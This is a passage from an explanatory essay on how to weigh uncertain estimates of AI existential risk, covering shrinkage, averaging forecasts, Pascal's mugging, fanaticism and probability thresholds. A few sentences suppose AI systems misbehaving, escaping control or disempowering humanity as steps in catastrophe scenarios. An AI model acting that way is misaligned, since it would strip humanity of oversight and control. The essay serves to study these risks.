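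As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate before comparing them. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, this lowers the highest estimate but doesn't change the order. The order can change when some estimates are much noisier than others, as it did with the beers.

### Two dangers at 1 per cent

Suppose researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 per cent for a volcano and 1 per cent for AI. The volcano figure comes from eruption records and tested physics, and the AI figure comes mostly from argument. (Both figures are made up.)

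The chances of disasters range over many powers of ten, so it is easier to use base-10 logarithms, where 1 per cent is −2 and one in 10,000 is −4. Suppose a reader's prior for either danger is centred on one in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. She thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The error in the volcano estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. The error in the AI estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so that estimate is typically off by a factor of ten.

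If the prior and the errors follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, she should average the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation. Dario Amodei wrote up the mathematics for Karnofsky's essay. The volcano estimate gets a weight of 1/0.2², or 25, against 1 for the prior:

(25 × −2 + 1 × −4) / 26 = −2.08, or about 0.84 per cent

The AI estimate gets the same weight as the prior:

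(1 × −2 + 1 × −4) / 2 = −3, or 0.1 per cent

Those results are medians, meaning that she thinks the true chance is as likely to be above them as below. The means are higher.

| | Volcano | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Median after shrinkage | 0.84% | 0.1% |
| Mean after shrinkage | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The mean falls less than the median because she is still unsure, and upward errors affect the mean more than downward ones. After the adjustment, her uncertainty about AI has a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. One standard deviation above the median is 0.5 per cent, an increase of 0.4 of a percentage point, while one below it is 0.02 per cent, a decrease of only 0.08 of a point.

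Expected losses depend on the mean, as they did for the forecaster who was torn between one in a million and one in ten. Judged by the medians, the AI danger is about an eighth as likely as the volcano. Judged by the means, it is about two-fifths as likely. So the reader should discount the AI estimate, but by much less than the medians suggest. (She may also dislike unknown odds as such, but that is an attitude to choice and doesn't change her estimate.)

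### The dispute moves to the prior

A reader who had expected 1 per cent all along would discount neither estimate, and both medians would stay at 1 per cent. Her mean for AI would be nearly 4 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the volcano, because the shakier estimate leaves a higher chance that the risk is very high. Thin evidence would then be a reason to worry more about AI than about the volcano.

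The AI median also depends on the width of the prior. If the prior is again centred on one in 10,000, halving its standard deviation lowers the median from 0.1 per cent to 0.025 per cent, and doubling it instead raises the median to 0.4 per cent.

BeerAdvocate can use the average rating of all its beers as its prior, but a prior for AI depends on which reference class we choose. Cowen and Alexander disagreed over whether to use inventions or rival species. Shrinkage can't settle that disagreement, and *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that the correction loses its guarantee if the prior is wrong.

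Karnofsky accepts that reference classes are debatable. He recalls that when BeerAdvocate weakened its prior, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones. But he denies that an uncertain prior lets people take rough estimates more or less literally, since everyone has some experience of how often grand claims come true. He would rather rely on intuition, which draws on many reference classes at once, and admit that it is intuition. He also concedes that this can be an excuse for believing what one wants. That is a serious concession in the case of AI, because the disagreement there is between people's intuitions.

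Discounting an estimate can also count the same scepticism twice. The formula assumes that the estimate leaves out the prior, like a reading from an instrument. That may be true of a number produced by multiplying guesses about the steps to disaster. But a superforecaster who says 0.38 per cent has presumably already lowered her figure to reflect how rarely the world ends. Shrinking it toward one in 10,000 would count that rarity again. A reader can still distrust her judgment, but then the discount should reflect how good she is at this sort of question, which the tournament couldn't show.

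### Bates and the wrong kind of average

The difference between means and medians has caused a dispute about AI risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that people who work on AI risk overestimate it because they handle uncertainty badly. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest that the funder Open Philanthropy ran to challenge its own views. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

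Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming someone builds AI with general abilities like a person's, they estimated the likelihood of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe through loss of control. The steps included safe systems being harder to build than unsafe ones and a misbehaving system growing powerful enough to disempower humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 per cent. When Bates asked for the overall chance directly, the average answer was 23.2 per cent.

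Bates then built thousands of artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't offset it, because even an answer of 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged. More than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3 per cent. Bates's headline figure for the risk was 1.6 per cent.

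That 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the square root for two forecasts or the cube root for three, and so on, then convert the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1 and 10 per cent, this gives 3.2 per cent, while the ordinary mean is 5.5 per cent. The ordinary mean of Bates's artificial forecasts was about 9.7 per cent, six times the geometric mean.

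*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the general question, argues for the ordinary mean using an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, which adds up to only 97.5 per cent even though one of the events is certain to happen. Commenters replied that geometric averaging has done better in practice for pooling forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and one showed by simulation that it can do better when experts see the same evidence at different times.

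Both sides can be right, because they address different problems. Geometric averaging may be a good way to combine several people's considered opinions. But Bates describes the artificial forecasts as worlds we might be living in, and the ordinary mean is the correct way to average risk across possible worlds. If we have an even chance of living in a world with a 1 per cent risk or one with a 49 per cent risk, our risk is 25 per cent. The geometric method gives 9 per cent, and anyone who used that figure to bet would turn down good bets.

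Mixing different people's answers is a separate problem. If an optimist gives each of the six steps 10 per cent and a pessimist gives each 99 per cent, their totals are one in a million and about 94 per cent, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47 per cent. Picking each step's answer at random from one or the other gives a mean of only 2.6 per cent, because nearly every artificial forecast includes some of the optimist's answers. Bates's respondents weren't that extreme, but the effect was still large. Multiplying each person's own six answers and then averaging gives about 17 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent when the answers are mixed.

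A similar problem affects the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, where a 50 per cent chance of failure for each safeguard gave a 6.25 per cent chance of catastrophe. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no view either way should put the risk higher than the model first suggests. For example, the risk is higher if the safeguards are likely to be good or bad together. If all four have the same chance of failing, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is 20 per cent.

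Bates is right that an average leaves out useful information. A 10 per cent risk might mean that the danger is moderate whatever we do, or that it is probably tiny but possibly enormous, in which case it is worth a lot to find out which. Bates also doesn't treat 1.6 per cent as reassuring, and compares it with a doctor's warning that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6 per cent chance of death.

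### When thin evidence raises an estimate

The estimates discussed so far have been high, and thin evidence has mostly lowered them. It raises very low estimates because, as Bostrom points out, a mistake in the assessment can matter more than the estimate itself. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, discusses such mistakes.

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000. The total is:

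(0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

That is a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A cleverer version of the argument with an estimate of one in a trillion would hardly change the total, unless it was also less likely to be wrong.

Shrinkage also raises very low estimates. If the reader with a prior centred on one in 10,000 sees an estimate of one in a billion that is typically off by a factor of ten, her new median is about one in three million and her new mean about one in a million, both higher than the estimate.

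People who are confident that AI is safe should therefore be careful with very small numbers. Fodor put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.0005 per cent. If there is a one in 20 chance that his reasoning is badly flawed, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the total is about 0.05 per cent, a hundred times his estimate. A sceptic can answer that the risk would be tiny even if the reasoning failed, which would make the total much smaller. In the example of the safety argument, if the risk given a flaw were one in a million rather than one in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion. The figure for the risk if the argument fails acts as a prior, and people will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about priors.

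Ord and Karnofsky argued about this approach in the comments on the 2011 essay. Karnofsky thought that allowing a chance of being wrong can look cautious without being cautious enough. Giving an extravagant claim a 90 per cent chance of being worthless still leaves it with a tenth of its estimated value, whereas shrinkage can reduce it much further. Ord replied that his method was consistent with Bayesian reasoning but used a different prior, because bell curves, even on a logarithmic scale, give too little probability to extreme values that might be real.

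The disagreement matters less for probabilities than for claims about how much good an action would do, since a probability can't exceed 1. For example, an argument might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, when the prior is one in 10,000. If the argument has a 90 per cent chance of being worthless, and the prior applies when it is, the combined estimate is about 1 per cent. If the argument is instead typically off by a factor of ten, shrinkage gives a mean of about 1.2 per cent. Either way, the risk is far too large to ignore, though a much lower or narrower prior would give a smaller number.

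### Getting better evidence

We can improve a thin estimate by making several that don't share the same weaknesses. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that rest on unrelated lines of analysis, because unrelated errors tend to cancel. In the volcano and AI example, four independent estimates of 1 per cent, each typically off by a factor of ten, would raise the AI median from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, while four people repeating the same argument would leave it at 0.1. The tournament's 169 participants spent months reading one another's reasons, so their answers provide much less evidence than 169 independent estimates would.

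Researchers can also study one step at a time. Bates recommends more work on questions such as how hard alignment will be, and less on the overall probability, because a firm answer to one step could rule out many of the low-risk or high-risk worlds. Some steps can be tested by experiment. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. This result covers one route to misuse with the models of the time, so researchers have to repeat such tests as models improve.

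Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest a method for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They point out that analysts tend to infer future risks from past ones, and that no one can assign a probability to an event that no one has imagined. Their proposal has three stages:

1. A team writes detailed scenarios of possible AI disasters.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
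3. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

Each round adds some events that no one had imagined, so people can at least argue about the numbers. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should make it harder for a team attached to its story to also set the odds. They also want the scenarios to describe causes and possible countermeasures in detail. They expect the process to reduce some fears and raise others, since a vague catastrophe can turn out to be implausible once someone has to write down how it would happen.

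One proposed precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind blew from the southwest at 5 to 10 miles an hour. The estimates had to cover property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened, but the insurers knew which buildings they insured and how many people worked in them.

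But the Atlanta question asked insurers only about losses, not how likely the bomb was, and for an AI catastrophe the likelihood is more disputed. An underwriter who reads a detailed story about escaped AI has no claims history to price it with, and the detail may push her estimate up or down, as the medical studies and the experiments on atypical cases found. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove deep ambiguity. The method seems most useful for disasters well short of extinction, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, where engineers can check the chain of causes and insurers know what a week without electricity costs.

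## If AI catastrophe deserves attention, must every far-fetched danger get it too?

Noah Smith put video games on his list of things that might end humanity. A team that writes AI disaster scenarios for insurers to price could write equally detailed ones about video games. Hardly anyone would believe them, but if a small chance of human extinction is enough to justify work on AI, it seems to justify work on video games too.

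### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence. The philosopher Petra Kosonen quotes his reasoning in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022): "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even someone who thinks God very unlikely should make the bet.

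The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that Pascal considered only one god. Other possible gods might reward other believers, and one might admit only atheists to heaven. Each god has some tiny probability of existing and offers an infinite reward, so Pascal's argument supports every religion and atheism too. The case for worrying about many far-fetched dangers has the same weakness. If one person imagines that video games will end humanity, another can imagine that they will save it by training the pilot who deflects an asteroid. Without evidence for either story, the two roughly cancel out.

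Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, described a version without infinities in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a shorthand for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

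The threat is almost certainly a lie, but it is hard to justify a probability small enough to offset such a large number. Under one standard method, a claim's initial probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Adding an arrow to the number hardly lengthens the description, but it makes the death toll incomparably larger. So the expected loss from refusing is gigantic. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay. But he had no formal reason for refusing, and he worried that an AI built to calculate expected values would hand over the money.

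*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 1,000 and declines. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely, which is a good answer as long as the probability falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows.

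Then the mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal concedes a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger can now promise any reward without lowering the odds. He offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for Pascal's wallet. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

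Pascal could have kept lowering the probability as the offers grew, and shrinkage toward a suitable prior has much the same effect. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post offered other replies. One asked why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third refused on practical grounds, arguing that anyone who gives in to unfounded claims involving big numbers will soon face many more of them.

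Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) makes the mugger's scenario more like those studied in existential risk research. As Kosonen retells the story, a stranger in a pub warns Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The brewery that makes a certain ale is developing a vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the descendant can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The stranger adds that an expected-value maximiser will always have to live like this, checking every action for its effect on human extinction.

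Part of the answer is that budgets are limited. Kosonen points out that the £2 would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk. The descendant can agree that the pint has a tiny chance of saving the world and still have better uses for the money.

The mugger can always raise his offer, but that advantage is also missing when we compare ways of going extinct. A rogue AI, an asteroid and video games could each kill at most everyone, so nobody can make video games more important than AI by raising the stakes. The comparison depends on how likely the dangers are and what people can do about them. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, video games have a chance of one in 100 million, and money works equally well against both, then treating them by the same rule means giving video games a millionth as much. A government that spent $1 billion on the danger from AI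 would spend $1,000 on the danger from video games.

The problem of Pascal's mugging returns if someone claims that a danger could be far worse than extinction, for instance by creating trillions of minds that suffer forever.

### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain modest good. It has serious defenders, though most people reject it immediately.

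*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) starts with a choice between two charities. With $2,000, one will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other would use the money to research computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Even if the donation had only a one in 10^100 chance of making this happen, the research would have the higher expected value.

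Wilkinson's intuition is that this must be wrong, but he doubts that intuitions about small chances are reliable. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an argument for fanaticism that doesn't assume expected value. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years, with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years, with a chance only 0.1 per cent lower, and she accepts again. She makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had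 less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Each swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways out:

- Accept the whole series, which is fanaticism (they call it recklessness).
- Refuse some swap, however large the gain and however small the added risk, which they call timidity.
- Deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

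Refusing a swap is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a raffle has a one in ten chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, with a 1 per cent failure rate, and even a failed machine would save 999. That is surely better. She then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machine fails, and continues in this pattern, with the failure rate staying at 1 per cent. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it fails. Someone who thinks that no number of lives could make up for a drop from a 10 per cent chance to 9.9 per cent has to turn down one of these improvements.

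Another way to refuse the devil is to put an upper limit on how good things can be. But then the value of what we do on Earth may depend on how close the universe already is to that limit. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be a trivial achievement if enough wonderful lives had already been lived in distant galaxies.

Fanaticism also has ugly consequences. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If it lands heads, Satan will create a colossal number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. He will repeat the offer for a billion years, and the chance that the coin ever lands heads is far smaller than one in 10^100. Pascal accepts every time, because Satan can always promise enough planets to make the expected value positive. Beckstead and Thomas add that a fanatic would have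 to prefer any chance of an infinite good to any guaranteed finite one, which leads back to Pascal's wager.

Neither side has an answer that most philosophers find comfortable. People who worry about AI can avoid the dispute, but only if the probabilities they rely on aren't tiny.

### Treating small chances as zero

The usual escape from the mugger is to ignore any chance below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Kosonen lists three proposed thresholds:

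| Proposed by | Ignore chances below | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 has this chance of dying within a day, and reasonable people ignore it |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | A man of 47 has this much more chance of dying within a day than a man of 37, and nobody loses sleep over the difference |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | It is close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row |

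Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times Monton's. Monton doesn't think there is one correct figure, and lets people choose their own within reason.

He does argue for choosing one, on the grounds that maximising expected value works well over a great many gambles, but a person's one life is too short for any of the real long shots to succeed. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people gamble with their own lives. He thinks it has less when they are trying to do good, because countless people make such choices and some of their long shots should succeed.

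The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that people may ignore outcomes with nearly zero probability. They may ignore outcomes with zero probability, and since nobody can work out probabilities with perfect precision, that rule needs a margin for error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too. People could then ignore chances twice as large, then three times as large, until they could ignore everything.

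*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) points out that a threshold also makes people indifferent to differences that matter. A factory manager who used Buffon's threshold wouldn't care whether a leak had a 1 in 20,000 or a 1 in 20 million chance of happening, or whether it would kill one person or a whole city.

The best defence of thresholds may be the more modest one that people are bad at estimating very small probabilities, so rounding them down to zero is often a good working rule. A commenter on *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, had believed as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion. Without some habit of ignoring remote chances, the child would have tried hard to stay still. The rule can still go wrong when the small chances add up.

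### A thousand small dangers

Suppose there are 1,000 independent dangers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending humanity this century. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold looks at the first, sees that its chance is below 1 in 10,000, and ignores it. She ignores the second for the same reason, and carries on to the bottom of the list. But the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.995 per cent

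That is about 1 per cent, or a hundred times her threshold. If she sorts the dangers into 50 groups of 20, each group has a chance of about 1 in 5,000, and she has to take all 50 groups seriously, even though she has learned nothing new about any of the dangers.

She could also dismiss a large danger by dividing it into parts small enough to ignore. Kosonen's example is extinction from an asteroid impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. Similarly, if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1 per cent, spread evenly, the chance in any given hour is about one in 88 million. Buffon and Condorcet could ignore the risk in each hour, and so ignore it for the whole century. Kosonen calls this absurd, and it is hard to disagree, but a simple threshold allows it.

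Cowen argued that we should be less impressed by the prospect of AI catastrophe because it is one of many imaginable futures. But if those futures include a thousand independent dangers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, their number is a reason to be more concerned about them as a group, though each one deserves only a fraction of that concern. A measure that worked equally well against all thousand would be worth about a thousand times as much as one that removed a single danger.

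The total also depends on the dangers being independent. If they shared a single cause, so that either all of them happened or none did, the chance of extinction would be only 1 in 100,000. The total is also only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. When there is no evidence for a danger, nobody can tell whether its chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million. At the lower figure, the thousand dangers have a combined chance of about 1 in 100,000, which is small enough for Buffon to ignore.

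Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, except to break ties. An outcome belongs to the bad end if the chance of something that bad or worse is below the threshold. Splitting extinction into separate outcomes by hour or cause makes no difference, because the total chance of an outcome at least as bad as extinction stays the same. The woman with the list would have to consider her thousand dangers together, and she couldn't ignore their combined chance of 1 per cent.

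Kosonen thinks tail discounting would rarely let anyone ignore extinction, even if its probability were tiny. Some possible futures, full of human or animal suffering, may be worse than extinction. If those futures are likely enough, extinction isn't at the far end of the ranking of outcomes, which is the part tail discounting ignores.

Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse the threshold rule, and Kosonen found that someone who follows it can end up paying for something she could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise version of the rule either brings back fanatical choices or makes people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

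### Whether AI is a tiny-probability case

Most published estimates of AI risk are far above these thresholds. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold, and Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is over a thousand times Buffon's. Fodor's 0.0005 per cent is below Buffon's threshold and just below Condorcet's, but still billions of times higher than Monton's. The post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to calling any argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging, and the objection seems right for most of these estimates.

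Ordinary safety limits are a more practical comparison. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial site should normally impose on a member of the public. The tournament's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, which is about one in 2,600 a year if the risk is spread evenly, or nearly four times that limit. Hubinger's estimate is more than one in 100 a year. The superforecasters' estimate is about one in 20,000 a year, or half the limit, so some serious estimates are within what regulators tolerate for one person. But regulators are usually much stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once.

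People who hold the higher estimates don't need vast stakes to explain their concern, because a 30 per cent chance of one child's death is enough to worry about. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes why he had avoided the subject. In some circles, he writes, a 30 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within five years is not an extreme view. He wondered how, if he came to believe it, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

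But the size of the risk doesn't show how much any one person can do about it. Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000. She starts from a deliberately cautious 0.1 per cent chance that AI will cause something at least as bad as extinction in the next 100 years, and assumes that spending $1 billion on safety would remove a hundredth of that risk, or one chance in 100,000. The donor's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it would remove one chance in 10 billion.

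The table compares this with Kosonen's other options, and adds the expected number of lives saved among the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive.

| $10,000 spent on | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | – | 2.5 |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.0002 |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 0.0000003 |

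On these figures, malaria nets save three times as many people as AI safety. Kosonen also counts people who aren't born yet, which favours the other three. The ranking depends on the starting estimate. With the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the AI donation would save about three people, slightly more than the nets, and with the AI experts' 3 per cent it would save about 25. All of this relies on the guess about what $1 billion would achieve, for which there is much less evidence than for malaria nets.

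Almost anyone would call the donor's chance of making a difference tiny. Buffon and Condorcet would treat one in 10 billion as zero. Monton's threshold is low enough that he could still count the donations to AI safety and pandemic prevention, but not the one to asteroid detection. In the interview, Kosonen considers three objections to prioritising the far future, and she calls the objection that such small chances should be ignored the strongest. A person can accept that the danger is serious and still say that her own contribution is too unlikely to make a difference.

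Kosonen replies with a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. If every operator fires, the chance that at least one hits is over 99 per cent. But if every operator ignores chances below Buffon's threshold, and firing has a small drawback, nobody fires and everyone dies. This is the grouping problem again, with actions in place of dangers. If the operators can solve it by considering their joint chance of success, donors to AI safety can do the same. If they can't solve it, that is a serious objection to ignoring small chances of making a difference.

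That is a good answer to someone who objects only because her own share is small, but it is less help to someone who doubts that the joint effort would work. The operators know that each extra shot raises the chance of a hit, while nobody knows this about AI safety research. The problem might be so hard that ten thousand more researchers would fail, or so easy that companies would solve it anyway, and in either case the small chances wouldn't add up to a large one.

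### Eight million lives

A calculation in Gowers's essay depends on this point. Jacob Tsimerman, co-author of the five-part classification of AI disasters, won a Fields Medal in summer 2026 and announced he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, though he was less worried than Tsimerman and didn't consider himself an expert. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1 per cent, that would surely be worth doing, because "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

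The sum is right if he means a fall of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 3 per cent to 2.9. That removes one chance in 1,000 of losing 8.3 billion people, which saves 8.3 million lives in expectation. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 3 per cent risk would fall by only 0.003 percentage points, and the answer would be about 250,000 lives.

A tenth of a percentage point is a lot to expect from one group of researchers. It is a thirtieth of the AI experts' estimate, more than a quarter of the superforecasters', and all of the 0.1 per cent that Kosonen started from.

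If the reduction were a million times smaller, at one in a billion, the expected number of lives saved would fall from 8.3 million to about eight. Eight lives are still worth saving, but the cost starts to matter. Kosonen uses an estimate that malaria nets save a life for a little over $4,000. At that rate, the original reduction would be worth about $33 billion and the smaller one about $33,000, which would pay a mathematician for only a short time.

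A fixed threshold handles this badly. Someone who used Buffon's would count the one-in-1,000 reduction in full and treat the one-in-a-billion reduction as worthless, even if it cost a dollar. Expected value gives a more sensible answer in both cases, but only if we can estimate roughly how much the work would reduce the risk. Gowers's 0.1 per cent is a hypothetical figure. He also reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term.

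## Do other dangers change what it is worth to prevent an AI catastrophe?

If a treaty or a mathematical discovery removed the danger from AI altogether, humanity could still die out in a nuclear war the following year. Removing the danger would then have given humanity one more year. Someone who points to the many other ways the world might end could therefore accept every estimate of AI risk and still think that prevention is worth less than it seems.

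The relevant quantity is background risk, the combined chance of all the catastrophes that a given measure does not target. Call it q, and call the risk from AI p. If the dangers are independent, humanity's chance of getting through the period is (1 − p)(1 − q). Removing the AI risk raises that chance to 1 − q, so the gain is:

(1 − q) − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p(1 − q)

If p is 10 per cent, the gain is 10 percentage points when there is no background risk, 9 when q is 10 per cent, and 5 when q is 50 per cent.

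The other dangers therefore have to be very large before they much change the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. Ord's estimates, 10 per cent for AI and one in six for all risks together, imply a background risk of about 7 per cent. Removing the AI risk would then raise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by 9.3 percentage points, rather than by 10, as it would if there were no other risks. The 2022 superforecasters put the total risk at only 1 per cent, which makes the correction negligible.

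Background risk doesn't change which danger is best to remove. If p is the probability of an AI catastrophe and q is the probability of a catastrophe from any other source, removing AI risk raises the chance of survival by p(1 − q), and removing all the other risks raises it by q(1 − p). Each gain is smaller than the original risk by pq, so removing the larger risk still gives the larger gain. Removing both gains more than the sum of the separate gains. If p is 10 per cent and q is 50 per cent, removing AI risk alone gains 5 percentage points and removing the other risks alone gains 45, but removing both gains 55. Progress against nuclear war and pandemics therefore makes AI safety more valuable, because people saved from an AI catastrophe are more likely to survive the other dangers.

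### When the danger returns every century

Measuring the chance of survival in percentage points leaves out how many future lives are at stake. Bostrom once imagined Earth supporting a population of a billion for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Such arguments from astronomical stakes make almost any reduction in existential risk seem more valuable than almost anything else.

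In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines what happens to such arguments if the danger comes back every century. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, each brings the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

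If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent every century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, and then faces the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is:

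fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. Removing it entirely is worth only one century. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to save.

The result is worse for pessimists if the reduction is measured in percentage points, because the same cut is then worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20 per cent. In Bostrom's scenario, a cut of a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives in expectation, but with a risk of 20 per cent a century it would save about 50. Bostrom assumes that humanity will probably last the full billion years if it survives this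 century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk below about two in a million every century.

That is a serious objection to astronomical numbers, but the remaining benefit is still large. Gowers hoped mathematicians might remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk. At Ord's total risk of one in six, that reduction is worth 0.6 per cent of a century, or about 5 billion years of life for a constant population of 8.3 billion. The people alive today would gain about 330 million of those years, if each person saved had 40 left. Counting future generations therefore multiplies the benefit by about fifteen, whereas the astronomical argument would multiply it by millions.

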